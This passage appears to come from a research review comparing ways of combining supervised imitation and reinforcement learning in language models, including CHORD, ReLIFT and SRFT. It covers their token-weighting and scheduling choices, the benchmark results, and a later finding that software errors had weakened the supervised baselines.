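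A second version of CHORD keeps μ fixed and multiplies the imitation loss for each word or word piece by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already gives it. The weight is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. This version scored 62.5% on the competition problems and 56.2% on the broader test. This weighting might be a poor way to correct a private convention, though. If an agent gives the human word a probability of 1%, the imitation update is about a hundred times weaker than it would be without the weighting, and this is where the agent most needs correction.

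The two versions had similar competition scores but very different styles, so accuracy alone would not show how much of the examples' style a model had adopted. The original model's maths answers averaged 659 tokens (words or word pieces), and the examples averaged 6,132. The model's answers averaged 6,081 tokens with the fading schedule and 2,444 in the version that weights each word.

### Returning to examples for the hardest questions

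*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLIFT, a method that returns to supervised training only when needed. During reward training, ReLIFT stores a correct worked solution to each question that the model gets wrong on every attempt. When it has enough solutions for a batch, it makes one supervised update and then goes back to reward training. These updates become rarer as the model improves.

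Timing mattered more than it had in the image game. When Ma and colleagues made a supervised update after every reward update, training collapsed. When they made one after every eight reward updates, training didn't collapse, but accuracy was lower and answers were longer than with ReLIFT's adaptive schedule. They reported an average of 52.6% for ReLIFT and 50.8% for a two-stage schedule that used the same number of examples.

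Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) later found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that software errors had weakened the supervised baselines in several such comparisons. One error made the program use only the first part of each batch in some training setups. Another gave parts of a batch equal weight even when they contained different amounts of text. Fixing both raised the supervised model's average score on six tests from 48.3% to 54.0%.

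They then compared a corrected two-stage schedule with five mixed methods. The table shows averages for the same 7-billion-parameter model on six maths tests and three tests in other subjects.

| Schedule | Maths | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised only, corrected | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| Supervised, then reward, corrected | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ReLIFT, rerun by Limozin and colleagues | 48.8% | 56.2% |
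| SRFT, both losses in every batch, as published | 53.2% | 62.5% |

The two-stage schedule did best in maths, while SRFT still did best in other subjects. With a Llama model that had been trained on less maths, the two-stage schedule averaged 43.7% and the best mixed method 21.5%. Supervised training had made that model good enough to earn rewards regularly, whereas with the mixed methods it earned almost none at first.

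These results don't contradict the earlier advice to keep returning to human data, because the mixed methods combined both kinds of training from the start. Limozin and colleagues did not test adding a mixed phase after supervised training, which they say might still help. They also did not test CHORD or UFT, another method that combines the two losses. CHORD's main experiments start from a model that already follows instructions, so the comparison may give a different result in that setting.

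The comparisons show how schedules affect forgetting and problem-solving, and how easily a weak baseline can change the ranking. They don't test whether a partner can follow the reasoning, because a correct answer gets full marks even if nobody can.

The search also found no controlled study of language models that varies both the training partners and the supervised-loss schedule and then tests the resulting models with human listeners. Liao and colleagues came closest. They tested self-play models with people, comparing models that had earlier imitation training with models that had not, but the models always trained with copies of themselves.
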